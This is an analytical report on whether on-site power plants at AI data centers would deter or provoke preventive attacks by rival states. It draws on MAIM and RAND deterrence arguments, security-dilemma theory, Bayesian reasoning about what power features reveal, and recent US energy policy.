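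An attack on a private plant might also be easier to justify than one on a public plant. Under the rule of proportionality that Just Security describes, an attacker must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Blacking out a region harms everyone in it, but an attacker could destroy a plant that serves only a data center without cutting power to any homes. This argument holds only if the data center is a lawful target and the plant doesn't also supply the public.

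Reactors might discourage a strike because hitting them could release radiation. Space War's *UAE nuclear plant attack "serious compromise of nuclear safety"* reports that the head of the IAEA called attacks on nuclear plants "taboo" after the attack on the UAE's Barakah plant. But that taboo had not prevented the attack, and a rival could also strike the computers without hitting the reactors.

An American site's best protection is probably its location. The Naval War College professors expect most American and Chinese data centers to stay within their own countries, which protects them from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks". On-site power would not stop such an attack, but it removes some of the milder steps a rival could take first, which might make the rival give up or push it toward a strike.

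## Whether resilient power makes a preventive attack less or more likely

A state launches a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming a greater threat later. Strategists disagree about whether protecting AI projects would discourage such attacks or provoke them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), want states to keep their AI projects open to sabotage. Several researchers at RAND, a nonprofit American research organization, would rather make the projects hard to stop. Neither group has written much about power plants, so applying their theories to a gas plant beside a data center is mostly inference.

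### The case for leaving AI projects vulnerable

Hendrycks and colleagues start from the claim that a state with sole control of superintelligence could overpower all the others, perhaps even those with nuclear weapons. Other governments could not trust a promise to use such a system peacefully. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue for deterring "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They think such a recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one within months or years.

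The threat of sabotage works as a ladder, which a state would climb only as far as it had to:

| Step | Example | Does on-site power get in the way? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spies learn how far a project has got | No |
| Covert sabotage | An insider corrupts the training data | No |
| Open cyberattack | Hackers disable a site's cooling or the power plant that feeds it | Only if the target is the public grid |
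| Physical attack | Missiles hit the data center or its power supply | Only if the target is the public grid |
| Wider hostilities | Threats against targets unrelated to AI | No |

Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that a state could not protect a large AI project. Missiles can reach any data center above ground. They estimate that burying one would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get in once it was finished. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the time and effort spent defending against these threats would slow the state down in the race.

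They also think that trying to protect a project could invite attack, so they advise states not to harden AI projects in ways that others might see as a drastic escalation. If a state did so anyway and refused to negotiate, its rivals would have "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions and could consider stronger measures. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's critical essay, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a defender of MAIM suggests more bluntly that a state could threaten to attack a project for trying to build a large underground data center.

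### What this would mean for a power plant

On-site power removes one of a rival's milder options for escalation, causing a blackout. A blackout leaves the computers intact, so the two governments can still back down. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to escalate gradually, partly to show the other side how alarmed they are at each step. With fewer steps available, a rival might resort to a missile strike sooner.

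In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a similar standoff. Both are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants the world to be able to halt advanced AI development. They think the standoff would be stable only while states could both see and sabotage each other's projects. Security would have to keep the technology from terrorists while still being weak enough for a rival government to get in. An on-site gas plant makes one kind of sabotage harder, though it does not hide a project.

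A state that counts on blacking out a site can also do so only until the site's own plant starts up, so it might prefer to act early. Developers who ordered turbines or engines in late 2025 faced waits of one to three years, which would give a rival plenty of time. Acting early makes more sense against a site that already trains on grid power and is adding its own plant than against one still waiting for power. The latter isn't training anything, and attacking it would only delay a project that might never have become dangerous. The rival would also have to know which of the many sites under construction mattered.

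A rival could act early without a military strike, for example by having saboteurs tamper with a plant's control equipment before it arrived. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on AI as an instrument of national power, suggests that propaganda could exploit local resentment of data centers and their power and water projects. A foreign campaign against a plant's air permit would be much safer for the rival than a missile attack and might delay the site by months.

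Hendrycks and Khoja expect a state that hardens its projects to have less money and effort left for research, so a rival can infer something about the state's aims from its willingness to accept that loss. An on-site gas plant, unlike burying a data center, usually gets the data center running sooner. A state that wasn't seeking dominance would want the plant too, so a rival should find it much less alarming than a buried data center. A tank farm holding 90 days of fuel is closer to the buried data center, since it costs a lot and does nothing to speed up the project.

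### The case for making AI projects hard to stop

In the RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) reject an all-out race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most important tasks at least as well as people. They think the main danger comes from the expectation that whoever develops AGI first will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They urge the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare to counter rivals' new AI-enabled weapons. Their aim is to avoid disaster however the technology develops, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

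In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Mueller lists power generation and transmission as possible targets of a preventive attack, along with labs, chip factories and data centers. He argues that a state is less likely to attack if it expects to fail. Spare capacity and quick repairs help create that expectation and give their owner little ability to attack anyone else, so Mueller thinks many such measures pose little or no threat to a rival.

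He also sees limits to this approach, and they apply to on-site power. An attacker can choose the weakest point, so a defense that leaves other weak points open may help little. A data center with its own engines still has an exposed pipeline and buildings. Protection also deters poorly when the attacker loses almost nothing by trying. A government might try to hack a private power plant even if it thought it would probably fail. Finally, a state cannot protect its projects as fully as possible while also keeping them vulnerable to reassure a rival.

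In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, another RAND essay, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China each formally commit not to attack the other's AI progress, and that the United States disperse, harden and duplicate parts of its own AI infrastructure. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, and sooner in some fields than in others. If so, no single moment would be worth a war, and a rival would have less to fear from a data center that was hard to stop.

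*ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), an anonymous blog review of the Rideout paper, objects that Chinese leaders might interpret hardening as preparation for a breakout, even if the Americans meant it defensively. The reviewer offers no evidence about Chinese thinking. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and don't expect a sudden, decisive defeat. That view could change, which would make the objection serious.

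A government could get some of the same protection by strengthening the public grid. Johns Hopkins APL (2025), a university laboratory that does defense research, points out that if generators and batteries are spread around the country, an attacker has to disrupt far more targets to cause a blackout. A stronger grid would protect homes and hospitals as well as data centers, so a rival would have less reason to think the government was fortifying an AI project.

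### Whether a rival would carry out the threat

On-site power neither prevents nor provokes an attack if no state would sabotage a rival's AI project anyway. Mazarr, Mueller and Iskander Rehman argued in an earlier essay that none would. They wrote that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. They also doubted that the threat of sabotage would stop a state from pursuing AI, because a state that gives up its program loses about as much as one whose program a rival destroys. Mueller and Mazarr also wrote the RAND proposals for resilience, so these works shouldn't count as independent support for one another.

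Wildeford and Delaney agree that the threat is weak. AI improves gradually, so it is harder to say which advance should trigger a response than it is with a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable. A company might rebuild a damaged data center or move its training elsewhere. The United States could also deter the sabotage. Its 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and China might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney also wrote, in April 2025, that governments regarded missile strikes on data centers as unacceptable. Iran's attacks in 2026 have weakened that point, although Iran was not trying to stop an AI project.

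MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis, concludes that sabotage would probably delay a project without ending it. His example is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment plant but probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept going. He thinks a delay is too small a penalty to deter a state that hopes for world dominance. A rival would have to threaten something else the state valued, such as targets unrelated to AI, which a power plant at the data center would not protect.

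Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the critics hold MAIM to the standards of nuclear retaliation. They argue that a state that sabotages a project before it finishes doesn't need a force that can survive a first strike, and that it doesn't matter whether anyone can identify the culprit. They compare this with American efforts to keep Iran from building a nuclear weapon. They also argue that red lines can be vague and still work. American generals have never said exactly how severe a cyberattack would have to be to trigger a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test the limit. They add that sabotage could be useful even if it only slowed a project, because the owner would spend money on protection instead of research. In their view, the risk of war comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM.

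They have a good answer on retaliation and a reasonable one on red lines. They are less convincing on whether sabotage could deter a determined state, and blackouts are a particularly weak threat. An outage as long as Ukraine's in 2015 would interrupt less than 0.3 percent of a 90-day training run, even at a site with no backup. On-site power therefore removes an important threat only if the rival could keep the grid down for weeks.

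### The comparison with nuclear missiles

Missile submarines helped to keep the Cold War stable because they could survive a surprise attack and retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the logic into a formula. Suppose a first strike has a probability π of disarming the enemy. An attempt costs I, and if it fails, retaliation does damage D. The strike is worth making only if the prize is larger than

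V* = (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

If I is 1, D is 100 and the strike has a 90 percent chance of success, the prize has to be worth more than about 12 for an attack to be worthwhile. If submarines cut that chance to 10 percent, it has to be worth more than 910. Survivable missiles therefore make an attack far less attractive, and a country that waits is safe.

The paper assumes that a race to AGI offers no such safety. In its account, the first state to reach AGI dominates the others completely, so they cannot retaliate. If that state loses control of its system, the others share in the disaster. Under those assumptions, waiting can be as dangerous as attacking.

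On-site power at a training site doesn't protect a country's ability to retaliate the way a submarine does, because American missiles would still work if every AI data center lost power. Mazarr wants to preserve the ability to retaliate and argues that MAIM inverts nuclear deterrence, since Cold War stability came from neither side being able to strike first without suffering retaliation. The comparison would fit a data center that ran AI systems the country needed to defend itself, and keeping that site powered would make a surprise attack less tempting. At a site that only trains a new model, on-site power protects the project that the rival fears. If the model would give its owner a decisive advantage, the power plant helps secure that advantage.

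Analysts also disagree about whether AGI would give a state a decisive advantage to protect. In another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation, because nobody could fully test a disarming strike in advance and a state facing a perfect missile shield could still smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities. If he is right, a rival could let the project finish and still deter an invasion. Hendrycks and Khoja think superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Mueller stresses that leaders will act on what they believe, whichever view is correct. They may also not know what a data center is for, since the same chips can train a model one month and run it for the military the next.

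### When each side would be right about on-site power

A simple example with invented numbers shows how both sides could be right. Suppose a rival would lose 100 units if a data center produced a decisive AI capability. If it blacked out the grid, it would lose 2 units and have a 30 percent chance of stopping the project. If it launched a missile strike, it would have a 90 percent chance of stopping the project but lose 30 units because of the likely retaliation. The rival's choice depends on how likely it thinks the capability is and on whether a blackout would affect the site at all.

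| Rival's estimate that the site will succeed | Site that depends on the grid | Site with its own power |
|---|---|---|
| Under 7 percent | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| 7 to 33 percent | Blacks out the grid | Does nothing |
| Over 33 percent | Blacks out the grid, then strikes if that fails | Strikes at once |

In the middle row, the rival is worried enough to try a blackout but not to start a war, so on-site power prevents an attack, as the RAND researchers would expect. In the bottom row, the rival is frightened enough to strike, and on-site power raises the chance of a strike from 70 percent to 100 percent, as Hendrycks and colleagues would fear. A power plant could also move a site from the middle row to the bottom one if the rival took it as evidence of a breakout.

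The boundary between those rows depends mostly on how much the rival would lose by striking. If its losses would be 60 units, it would strike only if it thought success was at least about 67 percent likely. If they would be above 90 units, it would never strike, and on-site power could only help. An attack on the territory of a nuclear-armed state could easily bring losses that large, so the RAND view is probably the better guide for data centers inside the United States or China. It would also fit a war that began for other reasons. Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan, either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or its military. On-site power could then keep some data centers running, with little risk of provoking a rival that was already at war.

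Hendrycks and colleagues would have the stronger argument if a rival believed that one site was close to a decisive result and that it had no milder way to stop the project. A plant that runs on pipeline gas doesn't quite create that situation, because the rival can still cut the pipeline. Months of stored fuel or several reactors built to run without the grid might create it, if the power could last until the training run ended. The rival might then have to choose between striking and letting the project succeed.

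## How a rival would tell commercial power from war preparation

A rival would decide whether to attack a data center partly based on why it thought the owner had built the power plant. Political scientists have studied how states judge one another's preparations, and basic probability can show how much each feature of a plant should count as evidence.

### The security dilemma

States often make one another less safe by protecting themselves. If one country builds up its army for defense, its neighbor may fear an invasion and build up too, and two countries that both want peace can end up in an arms race. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Robert Jervis wrote the best-known analysis of it in 1978. Snyder's profile *Robert Jervis* (2000) explains his argument that the dilemma eases when defending is easier than attacking, and when observers can tell defensive preparations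 from offensive ones. A country with only forts and fixed guns can't invade anyone, so its neighbors can relax. Tanks are harder to judge because they can be used for defense or invasion.

On-site power is more like a fort, since it can't attack anything, but aggressors build forts too. In 1936, by Winston Churchill's account, the German foreign minister said that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of central Europe would see that France could not enter German territory and would rethink their foreign policies. The forts made it safer for Germany to act elsewhere. A rival could similarly worry that a data center able to keep running through an attack would make it safer for its owner to act elsewhere.

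Governments have long judged projects like these by their commercial value. Railways caused many disputes before the First World War because they could carry either goods or troops. A line with no trade to carry was more alarming than one between two busy cities. In 1906 Britain dismissed a Russian protest about British activities in part of Persia, arguing that the district could matter to Russia only for attacking the Indian frontier or making Britain fear an attack.

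### Why some evidence is harder to fake

Jervis also distinguished signals from indices. An index is an indicator that a state can't fake, either because faking it would be too expensive or because it is too basic to what the state is and does. A site with no stored fuel is close to being an index, because it can't run through a fuel cutoff whatever its owner intends.

A state can also choose to do something costly in order to reassure a rival. Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) concludes that this can work if trustworthy states will take bigger risks for the sake of cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe his model as a game with two rounds. Two states each choose whether to cooperate, first over a smaller issue and then over a larger one, and neither knows whether the other is benign or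 hostile. They use these payoffs:

| Outcome for a state | If it is benign | If it is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Both states cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits the other | 1 | 2 |
| The other exploits it | −1 | −1 |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |

Suppose each state thinks the other has a probability t of being benign, and the first round matters α times as much as the second. When t is below one-half, these payoffs imply that cooperating in the first round proves a state benign if

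2t < α < 2t ÷ (1 − 2t)

If t is 20 percent, the first round has to matter between 40 and 67 percent as much as the second. Below that range, a hostile state would also cooperate so that it could cheat in the second round, when more is at stake, and above it, a benign state would not risk cooperating. When t is 10 percent, the range shrinks to between 20 and 25 percent. Kydd's main result is that some range always exists, but it is narrow for a state that its rival deeply mistrusts.

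Yoder and Haynes had people play this game in a laboratory. As the model predicts, cooperation in the first round was most convincing when the stakes were moderate. But players cooperated much less often than predicted, and low initial trust did more harm than the model implies. A real government might therefore need more reassurance than the theory suggests.

Leaving out a large fuel store could reassure a rival, because it would be a small sacrifice for a commercial owner but a large one for an owner preparing for a blockade. *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (Montgomery, 2006) points out that reassurance is difficult when defense has the advantage, because every state then buys defensive equipment. The boom in on-site power makes reassurance difficult in a similar way, because owners with very different plans are buying the same engines.

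### How much one feature should count

In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles written for the CIA, Heuer (1999) advises analysts to judge evidence by its "diagnosticity", or how well it separates one explanation from another. A fever, for example, is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness it is. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he recommends drawing a grid with possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side.

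For a data center's power supply, one explanation is that the site is purely commercial. The other is that it is a wartime site, meaning that its owner or government designed it to keep running after an enemy cut off its power or fuel. A feature is evidence of wartime purpose only so far as it is likelier at a wartime site than at a commercial one. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds after seeing the feature = odds before × (chance of the feature at a wartime site ÷ chance at a commercial site)

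All the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose an analyst starts by thinking that 2 percent of large AI sites are wartime sites. Of the commercial sites, 30 percent have a gas plant and 0.5 percent have fuel for 90 days. Of the wartime sites, 90 percent have a gas plant and 50 percent have the fuel. Among 10,000 sites, the analyst would expect these numbers:

| Sites | Wartime | Commercial | Share that are wartime |
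|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 9,800 | 2 percent |
| With a gas plant | 180 | 2,940 | about 6 percent |
| With a 90-day fuel store | 100 | 49 | about 67 percent |

Each row starts again from the original 2 percent chance of a wartime purpose. The gas plant triples the odds, which still leaves that purpose unlikely, while the fuel store multiplies them by 100.

The absence of a feature is evidence too. A site without a 90-day fuel store would have about a 1 percent chance of being a wartime site, because half of the wartime sites don't have one. A site without a gas plant would have about a 0.3 percent chance. In this example, having a fuel store is much stronger evidence of a wartime site than having a gas plant, but lacking a gas plant is stronger evidence against one than lacking a fuel store.

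The results depend heavily on the inputs:

| Change to the example | After seeing a gas plant | After seeing a 90-day fuel store |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 percent | 67 percent |
| Only 0.2 percent of sites are wartime sites | 0.6 percent | 17 percent |
| 10 percent of sites are wartime sites | 25 percent | 92 percent |
| 85 percent of commercial sites have a gas plant | 2 percent | 67 percent |
| 5 percent of commercial sites have the fuel store | 6 percent | 17 percent |
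| Wartime owners hide nine in ten of their fuel stores | 6 percent | 17 percent |

An analyst could estimate some of these inputs for commercial sites from permits and satellite images, because there are many such sites. No wartime AI data center is publicly known, so the figures for wartime sites would be guesses. Even the figure for commercial fuel stores is uncertain, because a company with a nervous board could afford a large reserve, though few companies would see a reason to buy one. At $3 a gallon, 90 days of diesel for a 1 GW site would cost about $430 million, not counting the tanks. That is roughly two weeks of revenue from a gigawatt of AI computing, using the lower estimates.

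An analyst can also go wrong by treating features that tend to occur together as independent evidence. If the gas plant and the fuel store were independent, seeing both would multiply the odds by 300 and raise the estimate to 86 percent. But if nobody would store 90 days of fuel without a plant to burn it, the plant adds nothing once the analyst has seen the tanks, and the estimate should stay at 67 percent. The error grows with the number of features. Three independent features that each tripled the odds would raise an estimate of 2 percent to about 36 percent. If all three followed from a single decision to leave the grid, the estimate should rise only to about 6 percent.

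The definition of a wartime site also limits the test. A government might store fuel because it feared an attack or because it was planning a breakout. If both kinds of government were equally likely to build the store, a rival that saw it could tell that the government was preparing for war, but not for which reason.

### What each power feature reveals

The table ranks the main features of a site's power supply by how much they should worry a rival. The order is a judgment.

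| Feature, most revealing first | Commercial explanation | What would make it more suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel for weeks or months | Winter gas shortages can justify several days of storage | A store that would last most of a training run |
| Buried or armored generators | Storms, noise, vandals or gunfire | Protection against missiles at a site with no obvious threat |
| Refusal of an available grid connection | High fees, slipping dates or a duty to cut load on request | A cheap, guaranteed connection that the owner could use at once |
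| Spare capacity | Breakdowns, servicing, hot weather or rented machines awaiting removal | More than twice the site's peak load from small engines at a finished site |
| Ability to start without the grid | An off-grid plant needs this after any blackout | Very little |
| On-site generation | The wait for a grid connection | Very little |

Long-term fuel storage would be the clearest sign of war preparation because it has almost no use unless deliveries stop for a long time. A rival could infer very little from a few days' worth of fuel.

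Protecting the generators adds cost without making them run any longer. The history of rockets suggests that this kind of spending can reveal a military purpose. In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way in the early 1960s. By the 1970s, the missiles were in hardened underground silos because they had to survive an attack. Space agencies cared more about how much a rocket could lift, so they kept theirs above ground. Observers could then easily tell the two apart.

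A concrete wall around engines would be much weaker evidence of war preparation than a missile silo, because the Moore County substation shootings gave every owner of electrical equipment a reason to want such a wall. Burying a gigawatt of engines would be stronger evidence than a wall. Buried engines need huge amounts of air and somewhere to send their exhaust and heat, so a company would have to pay for ventilation and cooling and probably wait longer for its power.

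An owner's refusal of a grid connection is hard to interpret because outsiders seldom know what the utility offered. An owner whose plant is already running might reasonably decline a poor offer. If the terms were good, refusing would mean giving up a cheap second supply, which even a wartime planner would normally want to keep. Such a refusal might suggest that the owner wanted to avoid the grid operator's orders or disturbances on the network.

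Grid operators pay some ordinary power stations to be able to start without the grid, so that they can help restart the network after a blackout. Every off-grid site needs the same ability, so an analyst should not count it as separate evidence.

### When governments judged intent from size or stocks

In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. The centrifuges in such plants can enrich uranium for reactor fuel or for bombs. Crail's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed* quotes President Obama as saying that the plant's "size and configuration" did not fit a peaceful program. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), an official said that Fordow would hold about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to make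 commercial sense but "the right size" for a bomb or two a year.

According to the same briefing, about 4,000 working centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main plant, were producing 2 kilograms of low-enriched uranium a day. At that rate, Fordow's 3,000 centrifuges would have produced about 550 kilograms a year. A large power reactor needs roughly 20 tonnes a year, so Fordow would have taken more than 35 years to make one year's fuel.

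Size was not the only evidence. Iran Watch's *Public Points for Qom Disclosure* (2009), a set of American talking points, emphasizes that the Fordow site was covert and fitted a pattern of concealment. Iran told inspectors that it wanted a backup plant in case someone bombed Natanz, which explains why Fordow was underground better than why it was so small. A government could make much the same argument for a data center that can keep running during an attack.

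The American reading has held up fairly well. Iranian documents that Israel seized in 2018 describe plans for an underground plant to make weapons-grade uranium. Iran later enriched uranium at Fordow to 60 percent, although most power reactors need less than 5 percent. Iran isn't known to have made a bomb from that uranium.

China's oil reserves are a less certain case. Some American analysts think China has been filling its tanks to prepare for a blockade during a war over Taiwan. Estimates from 2025 put its crude stocks at roughly 1.2 to 1.4 billion barrels, enough to replace imports of about 11 million barrels a day for 110 to 127 days. The International Energy Agency, a group of mostly rich oil-importing countries, requires its members to hold at least 90 days of net imports, and Japan held more than 200 days' worth before the 2026 war in the Gulf.

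China therefore holds about as much oil as a cautious importer might want, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 showed that a country may need such a reserve during a war it isn't fighting. The timing of purchases could be better evidence than the total. A trader would buy when oil was cheap and stop when prices rose, while a government that expected a war soon might keep buying at almost any price. China did buy heavily during the price slump of 2020. The military explanation may still be partly right, but nobody outside the Chinese government can confirm it.

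American hawks made a similar argument about Soviet civil defense in the 1970s. The Soviet Union had shelters, plans to evacuate its cities and more than 100,000 full-time civil-defense staff. Critics such as George Keegan, a former head of Air Force intelligence, took this as a sign that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war. The CIA disagreed in 1978. It estimated that blast shelters could hold at least 10 to 20 percent of the urban population, but doubted that the program would make Soviet leaders more willing to risk a nuclear attack.

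Later evidence mostly supports the CIA. After the Cold War, former Soviet officers and officials told American interviewers that their leaders had expected a nuclear war to be a catastrophe. A government that fears a nuclear war wants shelters at least as much as a government that plans to start one, and the hawks could have seen this in Switzerland, a neutral country that was building shelters for nearly its whole population.

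Fordow's size was useful evidence because it didn't fit the plant's civilian explanation. A tank farm with 90 days of fuel beside a data center wouldn't fit its civilian explanation either. But it would also resemble the Soviet shelters, because a frightened government might build it without planning a breakout.

### How analysts could get it wrong

A cautious analyst may assume the worst. Some political scientists, known as offensive realists, argue that states have to do this because trusting the wrong rival could be fatal. In the invented example, an analyst who treated every site with a gas plant as a wartime site would be wrong about 94 percent of the time. Worst-case thinking also gives the other side no reason to offer reassurance, such as by leaving out fuel tanks, because the rival will be equally suspicious of a site with or without them.

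Analysts can also go wrong through mirror-imaging, or assuming that others think as they do. A Chinese analyst used to a state-owned grid might find it hard to believe that an American company would build a power station just to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Americans, who know why their own companies are buying turbines, may wrongly assume that officials in Beijing know too.

A rival's intelligence agencies and political leaders may rely on different evidence. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), Yarhi-Milo examined more than 30,000 documents on how Britain judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. Intelligence agencies concentrated on military equipment, which they were good at counting. Political leaders relied more on their existing beliefs and on vivid personal impressions, especially from meeting the other side's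 leaders. A single conversation with a foreign leader, or a boast by the head of an AI company, might therefore influence a president more than a careful count of fuel tanks.

Reassurance may also fail to persuade the people who most need it. *Price of Peace* (2020) reports two survey experiments on how Americans responded to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Those who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their minds, so the deal pushed opinions further apart. If officials react the same way, leaving out a fuel store might reassure those who already thought a site was commercial but have little effect on hawks.

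Power equipment may get too much attention because the work inside a data center is hard to observe. An article from the Modern War Institute says that British and American aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test by catching radioactive particles on paper filters, and that some senior officials in Washington still doubted the result. It says there will probably be no comparable way to detect the first superintelligent system. A government that can't tell how far a rival's model has progressed may draw conclusions from the rival's turbines that the evidence doesn't support.

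The opposite danger is that a state could hide a wartime site among commercial ones. Vaynman and Volpe warn that a visible commercial AI industry can provide cover for military work. Suppose 20 of 1,000 large AI sites are wartime sites. If the total grows to 10,000 and all the new sites are commercial, the chance that any given site is a wartime one falls from 2 percent to 0.2 percent. A rival's analysts still have 20 to find, but they have less reason to look closely at any one site.

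A state that understood the test would also avoid the most revealing features. It could store gas in an underground cavern instead of tanks, or spread its diesel among hundreds of backup generators. If it hid nearly all its fuel stores, an analyst who found none would learn almost nothing. But hiding them is risky, as Iran found at Fordow, because a rival that discovers the deception will probably take it as further evidence of hostile plans. Ordinary developers keep secrets too, often using shell companies to hold down land prices or hide their plans from competitors. But they would have far less reason to hide a large fuel store from the inspectors who approve it.

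## How location and government involvement change the reading

A gas plant beside a data center in Texas has an obvious commercial explanation, because the developer would otherwise wait years for a grid connection. That explanation is weaker in a country where connections are quick. A rival state might also disregard it if the government called the site a defense facility.

### The American pledge on household bills

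American voters blame data centers for rising electricity bills, which gives politicians a separate reason to want the centers to supply their own power. In his State of the Union address in February 2026, President Trump promised that technology companies would "provide for their own power needs". The following week, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a pledge at the White House, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). Inside Climate News quotes Trump as saying of the data centers, "They need some P.R. help", and describes the promises as nonbinding.

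Under the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), companies agree to "build, bring, or buy" enough new generation to meet their demand and to pay its full cost. An on-site plant is one way to do this, but a company could also buy power from a new plant hundreds of miles away. The pledge is therefore a better explanation for why a company would pay for new generation than for why it would leave the grid.

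Two of the other promises assume that the site has a grid connection. The companies promise to pay for the power and lines that utilities provide for them, whether or not they use the electricity. They also promise to make their backup generators available, where possible, when the grid is short of power. A company that kept this last promise would have a public reason to own a lot of backup generation.

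A suspicious reader could still find grounds for concern in the text, which mentions national security and gives "self-sufficiency" as a reason for the companies to supply their own power. In context, self-sufficiency seems to mean only that the companies shouldn't pass their costs on to their neighbors.

Amazon says that one of the largest on-site power plants yet planned won't raise costs for Texas families. Thomas (2026), in *Amazon Is Behind One of the Largest Planned Gas Power Plants*, reports that the company bought a site in Pecos County, Texas, with a permit for 35 gas turbines totaling 7.65 GW. That is more than the combined capacity of all the on-site plants that Cleanview counted as operating in the United States in November 2026. The campus would start with no grid connection, but Amazon's spokesperson said it could move to grid service later.

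Texas issued the permit in January, before the companies signed the pledge, so the pledge can't be the original reason for the plant. Most of the on-site plants now running also predate the pledge. It mainly gives companies another reason to build on-site power, which they were already doing because of the wait for a grid connection. A rival might discount Amazon's statement because it was easy to make, but could check later whether the campus joined the grid.

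### What Executive Order 14299 does

The best evidence for the alarming reading is Executive Order 14299, *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (Federal Register, 2025), which Trump signed in May 2025. Its opening section calls for AI computing at military installations and national laboratories to have power that "cannot be disrupted by external threats or grid failures". That is a publicly stated wartime reason for resilient power, so a rival would not have to infer it from photographs.

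The order's legal effect is narrower. Trump told the secretary of energy to "initiate the process for designating" certain AI data centers as critical defense facilities, "where appropriate". To qualify, a data center has to be at a Department of Energy (DOE) facility or operate in coordination with one. The power plants, nuclear or not, and other electrical equipment it needs would then count as "defense critical electric infrastructure". A commercial campus with no DOE connection falls outside this part of the order.

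Summaries of the order tend to overstate it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Deploys Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025) says that the secretary must "designate" the data centers, omitting the secretary's discretion. Cleanview's *Fermi America (Project Matador)*, a company profile, describes the designation as already made, but DOE doesn't seem to have announced one for any AI data center. A foreign analyst who relied on these summaries could easily believe that a whole class of American data centers had official military status.

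Under the Federal Power Act, a critical defense facility is one that the country's defense depends on and that could lose power supplied by someone else. If the president declares a grid security emergency, the energy secretary can order utilities to protect the equipment serving such a facility. A designated data center might keep its power while its neighbors lost theirs. The act's definition of this equipment excludes anything the facility's owner owns or operates, so a data center's own power plant might not qualify. The order's broad wording applies only as far as the law allows.

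American governments often use national security to get around slow permits and scarce finance, which is also a reason not to take the defense label too literally. In the same order, Trump told DOE to set aside at least 20 metric tons of uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 percent for private reactors on DOE land that power AI and other infrastructure. That is about 22 times what the first American plant to make this fuel had produced by mid-2025. A reactor developer would want the fuel whether or not anyone expected a war.

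In April 2026 Trump used the Defense Production Act to let DOE support makers of grid equipment, pipelines and liquefied natural gas systems. According to ENR's *Trump Taps Defense Production Act to Address Grid Equipment, Energy Project Bottlenecks*, he cited financing risks, regulatory delays and market barriers. If pipelines in general are critical to national defense, calling one data center's power supply a defense matter reveals less about that data center. But an analyst in Beijing may not know how loosely Washington uses such language, and could reasonably take the president's claim literally.

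### Data centers on federal land

The federal government began offering its land for AI data centers before Trump took office. The American Public Power Association reports that President Biden signed an order in January 2025 to lease military and DOE sites for gigawatt-scale data centers. By April, DOE had identified 16 possible sites, including Los Alamos, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs. Axios' *DOE eyes 16 federal sites for possible AI data centers* (2025) quotes Energy Secretary Chris Wright calling the race for AI dominance "the next Manhattan Project". Trump revoked Biden's order in July 2025 but kept the idea of using federal land.

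DOE later chose four of the sites. Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025) reports that the sites needed room for both data centers and power generation. In July, NNSA, the federal agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at Savannah River, South Carolina, for a 1 GW data center with its own power plant (NNSA, 2026).

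| Location | Government plan | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Savannah River, South Carolina | 1 GW data center with its own generation | Amentum chosen in July 2026 to negotiate a lease |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Idaho National Laboratory | AI data centers and power generation | Proposals requested in September 2025 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | AI data center and power generation | No request for proposals by early October 2025 |
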